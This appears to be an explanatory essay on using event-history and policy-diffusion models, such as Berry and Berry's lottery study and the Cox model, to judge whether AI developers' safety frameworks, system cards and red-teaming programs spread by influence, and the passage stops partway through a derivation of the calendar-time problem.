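# Event-History and Policy-Diffusion Models Applied to the Timing of AI Safety Practices

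## Adoption dates as evidence of influence

Policy diffusion is the spread of a law or practice from one government or organization to others. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly among the American states. Since 1990 their main statistical tool has been event-history analysis, a family of models that estimate whether and when an event happens to each member of a group. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also adopted their safety practices one after another, on publicly recorded dates. Researchers can ask whether one company's adoption led others to follow, as they have asked about the states.

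Scaling frameworks are the clearest case for asking whether one developer's adoption of a safety practice led others to adopt it. A scaling framework is a developer's published policy for evaluating and limiting severe risks as its models grow more capable. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, put the first one into effect on 19 September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists eleven other developers that have since published their own, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver.

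Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), wrote that the original "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". Its evidence was timing, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, add that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. That claim is about content, so supporting it would require comparing the texts.

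Who deserves credit for a safeguard, and what to do next time, depend on why companies adopted it. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company's announcement encourages rivals to introduce similar policies, which then become industry standards or inform laws. If that happened, a company's public commitment achieves much more than making its own models safer, and others should copy the tactic. But the policies may have spread for other reasons. METR states that it introduced the concept in 2023, and sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, with four more joining later. Someone who thinks the summit caused the adoptions would put money and effort into summits.

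In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. There is more reason to worry if Anthropic's example led other developers to publish their frameworks than if they had their own reasons for publishing.

### The basic terms, with four invented companies

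Suppose four companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, could each start publishing a yearly report on the failures of their AI models. An observer watches them for eight quarters. Alder publishes its first report in the second quarter, Birch in the fifth and Cedar in the sixth. Dogwood has not published one by the time the observer stops.

Each first report is an *adoption*, the dated event by which an organization takes up a practice. The observer needs a stated rule for what counts, since a blog post about a single failure could be classified either way. The *risk set* is the group of organizations that could adopt at a given time and have not yet done so. ("Risk" comes from medical studies, where the event was often a death, and implies no harm here.) All four companies are in the risk set for the first two quarters. Three remain from the third quarter through the fifth, two in the sixth,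 and only Dogwood in the last two.

The *hazard* is the probability that a company still in the risk set adopts in a given period. In the fifth quarter one company out of three adopted, and in the sixth one out of two. The share of eligible companies adopting rose, but a count of new reports would show only one adoption in each quarter. Shares based on so few companies fluctuate widely, so analysts usually pool the periods. The four companies spent a total of 21 company-quarters in the risk set and produced three adoptions, an average hazard of one in seven per quarter.

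Dogwood is a case of *censoring*, the incomplete observation of an adoption date. The observer knows only that if Dogwood ever adopts the practice, it does so after the eighth quarter. Leaving Dogwood out because it has no adoption date would remove eight company-quarters and no adoptions, which would raise the average hazard from one in seven to nearly one in four. The practice would then seem to spread about 60 percent faster than it did.

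Birch and Cedar published one quarter apart, after two quarters in which no company did, but this timing is weak evidence of influence. The dates look like *clustering*, which means adoptions falling closer together in time than a constant hazard would predict, but chance alone produces a fair number of close dates. If each company still in the risk set had a one-in-seven chance of publishing each quarter, the chance that Cedar or Dogwood would publish in the quarter after Birch's report was about 27 percent.

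Two different histories could produce the same dates. In one, managers at Birch and Cedar read Alder's report, noticed that customers liked it and wrote their own. This is *diffusion*, a process in which one organization's adoption changes another's chance of adopting. In the other, nobody at Birch or Cedar opened Alder's report, but in the fourth quarter a newspaper exposed a string of model failures across the industry and both companies hurried to respond. This is a *common shock*, an outside event that raises many organizations' hazards at the same time. An analyst who suspects that Alder's move prompted the others will call Alder the *leader*, but in the second history Alder adopted first without influencing them.

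### From ranking states to modeling dates

The political scientist Jack Walker became interested in these questions while supervising student interns in Michigan's state capital. Lawmakers there often asked agency officials whether other states had precedents for a program under review, according to Baumgartner (2006), *The Diffusion of Innovations Among the American States*. In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), Walker set out to find which states take up new programs early, and why. He counted a program as an innovation if it was new to the state, however old it was elsewhere. His data give the year in which each of 48 states began each of 85 programs, and researchers can still obtain them as *Diffusion of Public Policy Innovation Among the American States* (Walker, 1972).

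Walker built a score from those years. For each program, the first state to adopt scores 1, the last scores 0, and every other state scores the fraction of the time between the first and last adoptions that remained when it adopted. A state's overall score is its average across programs. When the same method is applied to the four companies, Alder scores 1, Birch scores 0.25, and Cedar and Dogwood both score 0, even though Cedar has published a report and Dogwood has not.

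*State Policy Innovativeness Revisited* (Boehmke and Skinner, 2012) traces this flaw to censoring and shows that it distorts the other scores as well. If Dogwood finally published in quarter fourteen, Birch's score would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, though Birch had done nothing in the meantime. Boehmke and Skinner instead divide the number of policies a state adopted in a period by the number of opportunities it had to adopt one, which amounts to an average hazard.

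Virginia Gray's *Innovation in the States* (1973) plotted, year by year, the cumulative share of states that had adopted each of twelve laws on education, welfare and civil rights. Studies of other innovations, from hybrid seed corn to new drugs, had often found that such curves form an S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a leveling off. Contact between adopters and non-adopters would explain this shape. Early on there are few adopters to learn from, and near the end few states are left to persuade, so the spread is fastest in between. Gray turned this into a model in which each year's new adoptions depend on the number of adopters multiplied by the number of states still open to adopting.

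The model accounted for between 94 and 99.8 percent of the variation in the cumulative shares, but this is weak evidence of influence. A running total changes little from one year to the next, so last year's total closely predicts this year's whatever drives the process. A simpler model without the contact term did almost as well. Adding the term made a statistically significant difference for six of the twelve laws, and for none of the three on civil rights. Gray also noted that the bell-shaped spread of dates that produces an S-curve does not depend on adopters influencing anyone. Many small, unrelated causes acting on each state would give the same shape. Contact also cannot explain why the first state adopted.

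One law in the set shows how a rush of adoptions can look like states copying one another when it has at least partly another cause. States began to pass "mothers' aid", support for dependent children at home, in 1911, and eighteen did so in 1913 alone. Gray compared the strength of the Progressive Party, whose supporters favored such pensions, in the most recent elections before 1913. In races for governor, the party averaged 15.2 percent of the vote in the eighteen states and 6.5 percent in those that adopted later. Progressive strength in many states at once accounts for at least part of the rush, although Progressive legislators may well have copied one another too.

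Gray also doubted that a general ranking of leaders and laggards meant much. She compared the order in which states adopted each of her twelve laws. Of the 66 pairs of laws, only eleven had adoption orders that correlated at 0.5 or higher, and sixteen had a negative correlation. South Dakota, the slowest state overall, was among the first ten to adopt one of the laws. But Boehmke and Skinner, using 137 policies, found lasting differences between states. When they shuffled the states' adoption dates at random 2,500 times, the largest spread of scores from any shuffle was half the actual spread. Some states therefore tend to adopt early, but this tendency is a poor predictor of when they will adopt any single law. Similarly, a developer that published the first scaling framework may not have been ahead on red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its failures.

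*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) brought event-history analysis to the study of policy diffusion. It examined what made adoption more or less likely for each state in each year that it still lacked a lottery. This let researchers compare a state's own circumstances and its neighbors' earlier choices as explanations within one model. Dozens of studies followed. One of the largest, *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), covers 602 state laws. From 1950 to 2000, adoption by nearby states was among the best predictors that a state would adopt a law. Since 2000, the strongest predictor has been adoption by states controlled by the same party. Even with that much data, DellaVigna and Kim caution that their findings mostly describe how laws spread and do not establish causes.

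### The inference and its gaps

The inference at issue is that if other organizations' adoptions of a practice clustered after one actor adopted it, that actor's adoption caused the others. For scaling frameworks, the actor is Anthropic, which published its framework in September 2023.

When companies adopt a practice on different dates, one has to be first and the rest come after. If the four invented companies had picked their dates at random, one of them would still have "led" the others. The order of adoption is therefore not evidence of influence. Any evidence has to come from whether the others adopted sooner than they would have anyway, and whether those most open to the leader's influence adopted soonest.

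A second difficulty is that a common cause can lead developers to adopt a practice at about the same time, even if none of them is paying attention to another. A government that urges a practice on a whole industry can have this effect, and so can the pledges made in Seoul. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's advocacy of such policies. Berry and Berry also warned that neighboring states may act at about the same time because they face similar conditions, and the same applies to companies that build similar models for similar customers.

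The origin of the chain of influence is also unclear. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the 2023 original as "first-of-its-kind", which is accurate for public commitments. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals (now METR) with originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach". Walker described a similar case in a footnote. Seventeen states copied an Arkansas statute on retail prices, word for word or nearly so, but the Arkansas statute itself reproduced a model drafted by the National Association of Retail Druggists. A table of adoption dates would show the seventeen states following Arkansas but would omit the association.

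The number of followers depends on what an analyst counts as a framework. METR finds thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight, so a stricter definition would leave fewer adoptions to explain. Even twelve is a small sample compared with Gray's, which had up to 48 adopters for each of twelve laws. If influence did occur, dates alone would not show what kind it was. A developer might have judged that Anthropic's policy worked, wanted to look equally responsible, or feared losing customers to a rival that seemed safer.

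Finally, one company can influence when another adopts a practice without affecting whether it does. Suppose Anthropic's example led a company to adopt a safeguard in 2024 that it would otherwise have adopted in 2025. Anthropic would deserve credit only for the year's head start, because the company would have adopted the safeguard anyway.

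## What counts as adopting a safety practice, and when

To find out whether Anthropic's example led other companies to publish frameworks sooner, an analyst needs an adoption date for each company. The analyst must first decide what event counts as adoption, which of several dates to give it, and which companies belong in the risk set at each point. Each of these decisions can reverse a finding. An analyst who makes them after seeing the dates may, perhaps unintentionally, choose the version that shows influence. It is safer to write down the rules first and then check whether the result holds under other reasonable ones.

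### What counts as a framework

METR's December 2025 comparison records which of nine elements appear in each of the twelve published policies. Two of these elements matter most for defining adoption. Capability thresholds are levels of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Conditions for halting development commit a company to stop building a model if it becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The table shows how many policies qualify as adoption, depending on which elements the definition requires.

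| What a policy must contain | Policies that qualify | Companies that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| No particular element | 12 | None |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Both of these | 7 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| All nine of METR's elements | 6 | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The definition of adoption also affects which companies count as adopters. Suppose an analyst expects Anthropic's direct rivals to follow it more readily than other companies do, and compares xAI, whose Grok models compete with Claude, with Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. If adoption means publishing capability thresholds, xAI adopted and Nvidia did not, as the analyst expected. The reverse is true if adoption means publishing conditions for halting development. Two companies provide little evidence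 either way, but a few such reversals in a group of twelve can determine the result.

People can also read the same document differently. When METR made this comparison in March 2025, it found conditions for halting development in seven policies, but not in Nvidia's. METR's list of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows later revisions only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Nvidia, Cohere and Meta had apparently not changed their texts, yet by December METR credited each with an additional element. METR's staff probably judged the same words differently the second time. Researchers can measure this problem by having two people code every document separately and reporting how often they agree.

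IBM and Samsung each published something close to a framework. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes how the company already governed its AI and presents this as consistent with the aims of the Seoul commitments, but it contains no capability thresholds. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. It includes red-teaming and tests for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, but no thresholds for severe harm or conditions for stopping work. METR leaves both companies out of its twelve, mentioning them in a footnote as companies that published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments. Adding them would raise the count to fourteen and make the summit look more important and Anthropic less so, since both companies were responding to the summit's pledge.

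Some researchers' descriptions of safety frameworks suggest other definitions of adoption. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, name three core areas: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governance. An analyst could require a framework to cover all three. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades each company against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Grades preserve differences that a yes-or-no rule hides, but a model of adoption dates needs an event, so the analyst would have to pick a passing grade. A small change in that grade would change whether companies close to it count as adopters.

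### Which date to use

A company may start a practice internally, announce it, publish a draft and publish a final text on different dates. In a draft dated 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) set out a Risk Management Framework for "future models not currently in development". Most of its limits were placeholders, such as a threshold of "X%" on a test of hacking skill, with 30 percent as an illustration. The company planned to release an updated version within three months. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported on 14 May that the deadline had passed without a final version.

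The version dated 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) is not labelled a draft. It covers xAI's existing models and sets actual limits. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The draft had suggested the second limit as an example.

METR's March 2025 comparison included xAI's February draft and credited it with capability thresholds, although xAI had not yet settled the numbers. If a draft counts as adoption, xAI adopted in February and all twelve companies had adopted by March. If the analyst requires a final text, eleven had adopted by March and xAI followed alone months later. Counting the draft therefore makes the adoptions look more clustered.

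The final text also illustrates *interval censoring*, in which an analyst knows only that an adoption happened between two dates. The August document gives the date of its last update, so an earlier final version may have existed. If Çelebi's report was correct, xAI published its first final version after 14 May and no later than 20 August, a window of fourteen weeks. Dogwood's case is an example of right censoring, because only the earliest possible date is known. Samsung's *AI Ethics* is an example of left censoring, because it mentions an "AI Red Team" without saying when it began, so only the latest possible date is known.

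Event-history models can use such windows directly. Let S(t) be the probability that a company has still not adopted by the end of period t. Each kind of observation then has its own probability:

- Adoption in period t: S(t − 1) − S(t)
- Adoption after period L but no later than period R: S(L) − S(R)
- No adoption by the last period observed, T: S(T)

Suppose the observer of the four invented companies knows only that Birch published after the second quarter and by the end of the fifth. If the chance of adopting is one in seven each quarter, S(t) is (6/7)^t. The probability of adopting within the window is S(2) − S(5), or 0.735 − 0.463, which is about 0.27. An observer who recorded the fifth quarter as the adoption date would use a probability of about 0.08, which assumes that Birch did not publish in the third or fourth quarter, when it might already have done so. Always choosing the latest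 possible date keeps companies in the risk set too long and makes the estimated hazard too low.

Windows can also hide the order of events. If Cedar had published in the fourth quarter, nobody could tell whether Birch came before or after it. An analyst can run the model once with the earliest possible dates and again with the latest. If the two runs give different results about influence, the record is too coarse to determine which is right.

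Even an exact publication date can be much later than the date a company adopted the practice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, reports that the company began recruiting outside experts to attack the model in August 2022, about seven months earlier. IBM's gap is harder to measure because its 2025 document mostly describes arrangements already in place.

Companies wait different lengths of time before publishing a practice, so they may not publish in the order they adopted it. Suppose Birch had been writing failure reports for its own managers for a year before Alder thought of the idea. Alder would still publish first, in the second quarter, and Birch would appear to follow in the fifth. Alder's example might have persuaded Birch to publish its reports, but not to start writing them. An event that encourages everyone to publish at once, such as a summit, could also produce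 a cluster of documents about practices that companies had started years apart.

The right adoption date depends on the question. Publication dates suit a study of what makes companies disclose their policies, but a study of what makes them change how they work needs internal dates, which are usually vague or missing. If the question is whether companies follow a leader, the relevant date for the leader is when the others could have learned that it had adopted the practice. This is usually the day of publication, but it may be earlier if employees of different companies talk to one another.

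### System cards

A system card is a document published with a model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, a short document about a single model. Google researchers proposed the model card in a paper that Google's *Model Cards* dates to 2018, but OpenAI published one before Google Cloud did. OpenAI's *GPT-2 model card* (2019) credits the paper as its inspiration, and an early version lists its last update as August 2019. Google Cloud introduced its first two cards, for face and object detection tools, when it launched a set of explanation tools that SiliconANGLE (2019) covered on 21 November. An analyst who looked only at company publications would record Google as adopting the practice after OpenAI, even though Google researchers proposed it.

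Meta introduced the term "system card" for an AI document in February 2022, in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). The company argued that a model card gives an incomplete picture, because a product may combine several models with other software and human decisions. Its first system card explained how Instagram orders the posts in a user's feed. In June 2023, Meta announced 22 more, all explaining how its systems rank and recommend content on Facebook and Instagram (Fortune, 2023). Although these documents are called system cards, they have little in common with a report on whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon.

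OpenAI began a limited preview of DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). The company published a document called "Risks and Limitations" with the preview. The document's opening lines, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describe it as a summary of potential risks and steps to reduce them. That is close to the modern meaning of a system card, but the title does not use the term. A link in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the file was named "system-card.md". An analyst would need the file's revision history to know whether it had that name from the start.

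Anthropic used the older term, "model card", for longer. It applied the term to its reports on Claude 2 in July 2023 and the Claude 3 models in 2024 (Anthropic, 2024). By February 2025 it was using "system card", for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three reasonable coding rules give three different histories of the same documents.

| Coding rule | Earliest of these documents | Later ones |
|---|---|---|
| A published model card | OpenAI, by August 2019 | Google Cloud, November 2019; Anthropic, July 2023 |
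| A document titled "system card" | Meta, February 2022 | OpenAI, March 2023; Anthropic, February 2025 |
| A report on the risks and safeguards of a model that generates text or images | OpenAI, April 2022 | Anthropic, July 2023 |

A wider search might find earlier documents of each kind. Even within this set, Meta leads OpenAI by about a year under the second rule, but OpenAI leads under the third, which excludes all of Meta's early cards. Anthropic's lag behind OpenAI under the second rule also appears almost two years longer than Google Cloud's lag behind OpenAI under the first, even though Anthropic's main change in 2025 was to the title. Amazon would never count under the second rule because it calls its documents "service cards".

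OpenAI's documents contain evidence of influence that dates alone can't provide. In a footnote to the GPT-4 card, OpenAI wrote that the document takes inspiration from model cards and system cards, citing the Google researchers' paper, Meta's announcement and its own DALL·E 2 report. This is good evidence that Meta influenced the document's form, and probably its name. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would have published nothing without Meta, because OpenAI had been publishing model cards since 2019.

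### Red-teaming programs

Red-teaming programs are harder to date, because a company can run one for years without publishing anything about it. The word "program" also implies a standing arrangement, but much of the early public record describes single projects, several of which are listed in OpenAI's GPT-4 card. In February 2022, researchers at DeepMind described using one language model to attack another. OpenAI had outside experts test DALL·E 2 before its preview that April. A 2022 paper from Anthropic reported on people attacking language models to make them less harmful. OpenAI then engaged more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk to red-team GPT-4.

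Formal teams have a different timeline. Microsoft dates the official start of its AI red team to 2018. Google publicly introduced its own, part of an older security team, in July 2023. OpenAI announced a standing network of outside testers in September 2023.

If adoption means having a dedicated team, Microsoft comes first, by its own account. If it means publishing research on attacks against language models, DeepMind's example comes before those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If it means having outside experts attack a model before its release, OpenAI comes first. DeepMind's project would not count if people must do the attacking. OpenAI's early projects might not count if the arrangement must be a standing one, and its date would then move from April 2022 to September 2023.

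In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that it used "red teaming" informally for several kinds of adversarial testing and was working on clearer terminology. An analyst who searches company websites for the phrase may therefore find out when the term became fashionable. Companies that had long tested their software under another name would appear to have adopted the practice when they started using the term.

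Microsoft's date may also be too early, since a company describing its own past has some reason to choose an early starting point, and outsiders can rarely check it. Evidence from the time is better, such as job advertisements, conference talks or the names of testers in a release document. The GPT-4 card names dozens of outside testers, which makes its claim unusually easy to check. If such evidence showed that Microsoft's team existed by 2021, for example, the analyst could treat adoption as having happened at some point between 2018 and 2021.

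### When companies lapse

Most studies of policy diffusion treat adoption as permanent. Once a state adopts a lottery, for example, it leaves the risk set. But a company that publishes a system card for one model can fail to publish one for the next. An analyst who records only the first card will miss the lapse and may describe a practice as widespread while companies are dropping it.

Two cases from early 2025 show what a lapse can look like. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February, and METR dates the tool's system card to 25 February. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March, calling the release experimental, and published its model card on 16 April. If a card must appear by the day the public can first use a model, both companies lapsed for about three weeks, though Google did not lapse if experimental releases are exempt.

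The definition of a release matters in other cases too. OpenAI (2023) reported findings from an early access period for the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. The report came out before the broad release but months after a service for blind people began working with the model in March 2023, so it was late only if early access counts as a release. When Anthropic released Claude 2.1, it added an appendix to the Claude 2 card on the grounds that the underlying model was not new. It later wrote an addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic would have lapsed both times if every release required a complete new card, but not if updates were accepted.

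Frameworks can also lapse, but a broken or overdue promise to adopt one is not a lapse. xAI missed its own deadline in May 2025, and METR lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The analyst should keep these six in the risk set because they had never adopted the practice.

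A clearer reversal came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. This counts as the first adopter abandoning the practice if adoption means a commitment to halt development, but only as a revision if adoption means having a published framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

Renaming a policy can create a false lapse in the data. By the end of December 2025, xAI (2025) was calling its policy a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the wording of a California law on large developers, and it kept that name in a June 2026 version. An analyst who tracked documents by title would wrongly record that xAI had abandoned one framework and adopted another.

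Lapses need a separate count and risk set. Only companies that have already adopted a practice can lapse, and for system cards, only when they release a model. If adopters made twenty releases in a year and published two cards late, the lapse rate was one per ten releases. Dividing by the number of companies instead would make those that release many models look unreliable simply because they had more chances to be late.

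### Which companies could have adopted

Many AI companies were founded after the first adoptions, so they joined the risk set later, which statisticians call *late entry*. Anthropic, founded in 2021, could not have published a model card in August 2019. If an analyst measured from that date, Anthropic would appear to have taken almost four years to follow OpenAI. Measuring from its founding would give roughly two and a half years, and measuring from Claude's first public release, in March 2023, would give four months. The last starting point makes the most sense if a card must accompany a released model.

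Ignoring late entry can make one company seem to have influenced others. Suppose ten companies exist in the first year and two of them adopt a practice, including the suspected leader. Ten more companies start at the beginning of the second year. That leaves eighteen companies in the risk set, and four of them adopt during the year. The hazard therefore barely changed, from 20 percent to 22 percent. An analyst who counts all twenty companies from the beginning will calculate a hazard of 10 percent in the first year and 22 percent in the second. The hazard then seems to have doubled after the leader adopted, but almost all of the increase comes from counting ten companies before they existed.

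A subtler mistake is to choose companies by something they did later. METR's list is convenient and includes both adopters and non-adopters. But the twelve companies with frameworks, the six without, IBM and Samsung add up to twenty, the same number that signed the Seoul commitments from May 2024 onward. Using these twenty as the risk set from September 2023 means selecting companies partly because they later proved willing to adopt. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, is not on the list. Leaving out developers that neither signed nor published makes the hazard look higher than it was.

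This kind of selection can also reverse a comparison. Suppose four of Alder's ten close rivals publish failure reports, as do five of ten companies in other markets. Close rivals were slightly less likely to follow Alder. Suppose the analyst then studies only companies that later signed a pledge to publish. The rivals were cautious about the pledge, and only the four that published signed it. In the other markets, eight companies signed, including the five that published. Among the signatories, all four rivals published, compared with five of the eight others. Rivalry with Alder now seems to encourage adoption, although rivals in the full group were slightly less likely to publish.

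To avoid this, an analyst can decide which companies are in the risk set using only what was true of them at the time. For example, a company could enter in the quarter after it first releases a model above a certain size or test score, and leave when it adopts the practice or stops developing such models. The analyst can then treat signing the Seoul commitments as something that may have raised a company's hazard of adoption from the day it signed, without using the signature to decide whether the company was in the risk set eight months earlier.

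## Hazard models and how one actor's move enters them

An analyst who has dated adoptions and a stated risk set can estimate what raised or lowered the hazard. Political scientists have mostly used event-history models to test whether states follow their neighbors. Testing whether a whole industry followed one leader is harder, and the most common versions of the model cannot estimate the leader's effect.

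### One row per company per month

Suppose three more invented companies, Elm, Fir and Hazel, could each publish a plan for shutting down a model that misbehaves. Elm publishes one in the second month and Fir in the fourth. Hazel has not published one when observation ends after the fifth month. Fir competes with Elm for customers, and Hazel does not. The analyst writes one row for each company in each month it is in the risk set.

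| Company | Month | Elm had already adopted | Competes with Elm | Adopted this month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Elm | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Fir | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fir | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fir | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fir | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazel | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazel | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazel | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazel | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Elm's plan counts as an existing example only from month three, because each month's row may use only what was true before that month's outcome. Breaking this rule can produce large false effects. Therneau, Atkinson and Crowson (2026), in *Using Time-Dependent Covariates in the Cox Model*, took records of patients with advanced lung cancer and labeled a random 5 percent as "responding" to treatment at each monthly visit. Patients who lived longer had more visits at which to receive the label, so comparing those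 who ever received it with those who never did gave a hazard ratio of 1.9. An analyst would make the same mistake by recording a company as a member of an industry forum from the start when it joined two years later. Slow adopters have more time to join before they adopt, so membership would seem to delay adoption.

The model then links each row's hazard to the other columns. In the *logit* version,

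log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h is a company's hazard in month t. Each x is a *covariate*, a measured characteristic such as competing with Elm, and each β is the size of its effect. The term α(t) is the baseline hazard, which can change from month to month. A β of 0.7 doubles the odds of adopting, which almost doubles the hazard when hazards are small. The *probit* version is h = Φ(α(t) + β₁x₁ + …), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Both versions keep the hazard between zero and one.

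To estimate the coefficients, software searches for the values that make the observed table most probable. A row with hazard h has probability h if it records an adoption and 1 − h if it doesn't. The product of these probabilities across all rows is the *likelihood*. If every row had the same hazard, the likelihood would be h²(1 − h)⁹, which is highest when h equals the average hazard of 2/11, or about 18 percent. A hazard of 50 percent would make the table about eleven times less probable.

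The analyst also has to choose a form for the baseline. The most flexible is a separate term for each month, called a *period dummy*. But a dummy for a month without adoptions predicts the outcome perfectly, so that month's rows drop out of the estimation (Gilardi and Füglister 2008, *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*). This would remove six of the eleven rows above. A common alternative is to include t, t² and t³, which lets the baseline follow a smooth curve.

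### Berry and Berry's lottery study

Berry and Berry built such a table for the 48 contiguous American states from 1964, when New Hampshire started the first modern state lottery, to 1986. New Hampshire has one row, while a state that never adopted has a row for every year. By 1986, 27 states had a lottery. Berry and Berry left out Minnesota and Nebraska for the years when their legislatures were nonpartisan, which left 857 state-years, 3.1 percent of them adoptions.

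They expected neighboring states to matter for two main reasons. Officials can learn from a nearby state how a policy works, and people who live near a border can cross it to buy lottery tickets, which takes money out of their own state. The key covariate was therefore the number of bordering states that had adopted a lottery before the year in question. Its probit coefficient was 0.27, nearly three times its standard error (t = 2.86).

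The other covariates described the state itself. Adoption was more likely in richer states and in years with an election for governor, and less likely where many people belonged to fundamentalist churches. States where one party controlled the government were less likely to adopt, though Berry and Berry had predicted the opposite. They also concluded that financial trouble made adoption more likely, but the evidence was weak, with a t-ratio of −1.30.

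A probit coefficient is hard to interpret directly, so Berry and Berry converted their results into probabilities, using a version of the model without party control. For a state with average finances, income and church membership, in an election year and with no lottery next door, the model's terms add up to about −2.22. Since 1.3 percent of a standard normal curve lies below that point, the state has a 1.3 percent chance of adopting a lottery that year. Each neighbor with a lottery adds 0.25, the neighbor coefficient, to the sum.

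| Neighbors with a lottery | Year after an election, average finances | Election year, average finances | Election year, poor finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

In percentage points, neighbors matter most where a state already has other reasons to adopt. Berry and Berry present this as support for a theory of innovation in which outside examples help most when motivation is high. However, they acknowledge in a note that a probit model guarantees some interaction of this kind whenever the coefficients are not zero. Adding 0.25 to the sum changes the probability much less when the sum is very low than when it is higher. Finding the same pattern among AI developers would therefore not be evidence that the leader mainly influenced companies already inclined to adopt.

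A more serious weakness is that the neighbor coefficient may reflect factors missing from the model rather than influence. Berry and Berry expected that if neighboring states adopted together only because they were alike, controlling for their characteristics would shrink the coefficient toward zero, but this works only for characteristics in the model. Lutter (2011), in *The Adoption of Lotteries in the United States, 1964–2007*, notes that many New England states had inadequate tax systems and that the region had a deeper economic slump in the 1970s than the West or South. One yearly measure of each state's budget may not capture all of that. The equation also has no term for time. A state's count of neighbors with lotteries could only go up, so if lotteries were becoming more acceptable across the country, the neighbor coefficient would absorb some of that trend.

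### The Cox model

Most of the difficulty of choosing a baseline disappears in the model that the statistician David Cox proposed. Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, wrote the hazard as the effect of the covariates multiplied by an arbitrary, unknown function of time:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The function h₀(t) is the baseline, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio for a one-unit difference in a covariate. Cox's method estimates β without estimating the baseline. Each time a company adopts, the analyst asks how probable it was that this company, out of all those still in the risk set, would be the one. Writing βx for the sum of a company's covariate terms, the answer for company i is

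exp(βxᵢ) / Σ exp(βxⱼ)

where the sum runs over every company j in the risk set at that moment. The baseline multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels. Multiplying these fractions over all adoptions gives the *partial likelihood*.

Therneau and colleagues compare this to a prize draw at each event, in which a subject's covariates determine how many tickets it holds. When Fir adopts in month four, only Fir and Hazel are in the draw. If competing with Elm triples the hazard, Fir holds three tickets to Hazel's one, so it has a 75 percent chance of being the company that adopts. Month five adds nothing, because no company adopted. The Cox model uses which company adopted at each event and ignores the length of time between adoptions.

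The basic model also assumes that a covariate multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout, which may be wrong for a long process. Lutter extended the lottery study to 2007 and found that the causes of the early adoptions became less important as lotteries became normal. Gilardi and Füglister recommend multiplying a covariate by some measure of time so that its effect can change.

*When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa 2025) reports that Cox models have become more common in diffusion research, partly because researchers do not have to choose the shape of the baseline hazard. Leaving that shape unspecified has a drawback in a study of one leader.

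### The calendar-time problem

Let L(t) be 0 until the leader adopts and 1 from the next month onward. If the leader's example multiplies every other company's hazard by exp(γ), the analyst wants to estimate γ. Measured in calendar time, the fraction for an adoption by company i becomes

exp(γL(t) + βxᵢ) / Σ exp(γL(t) + βxⱼ)

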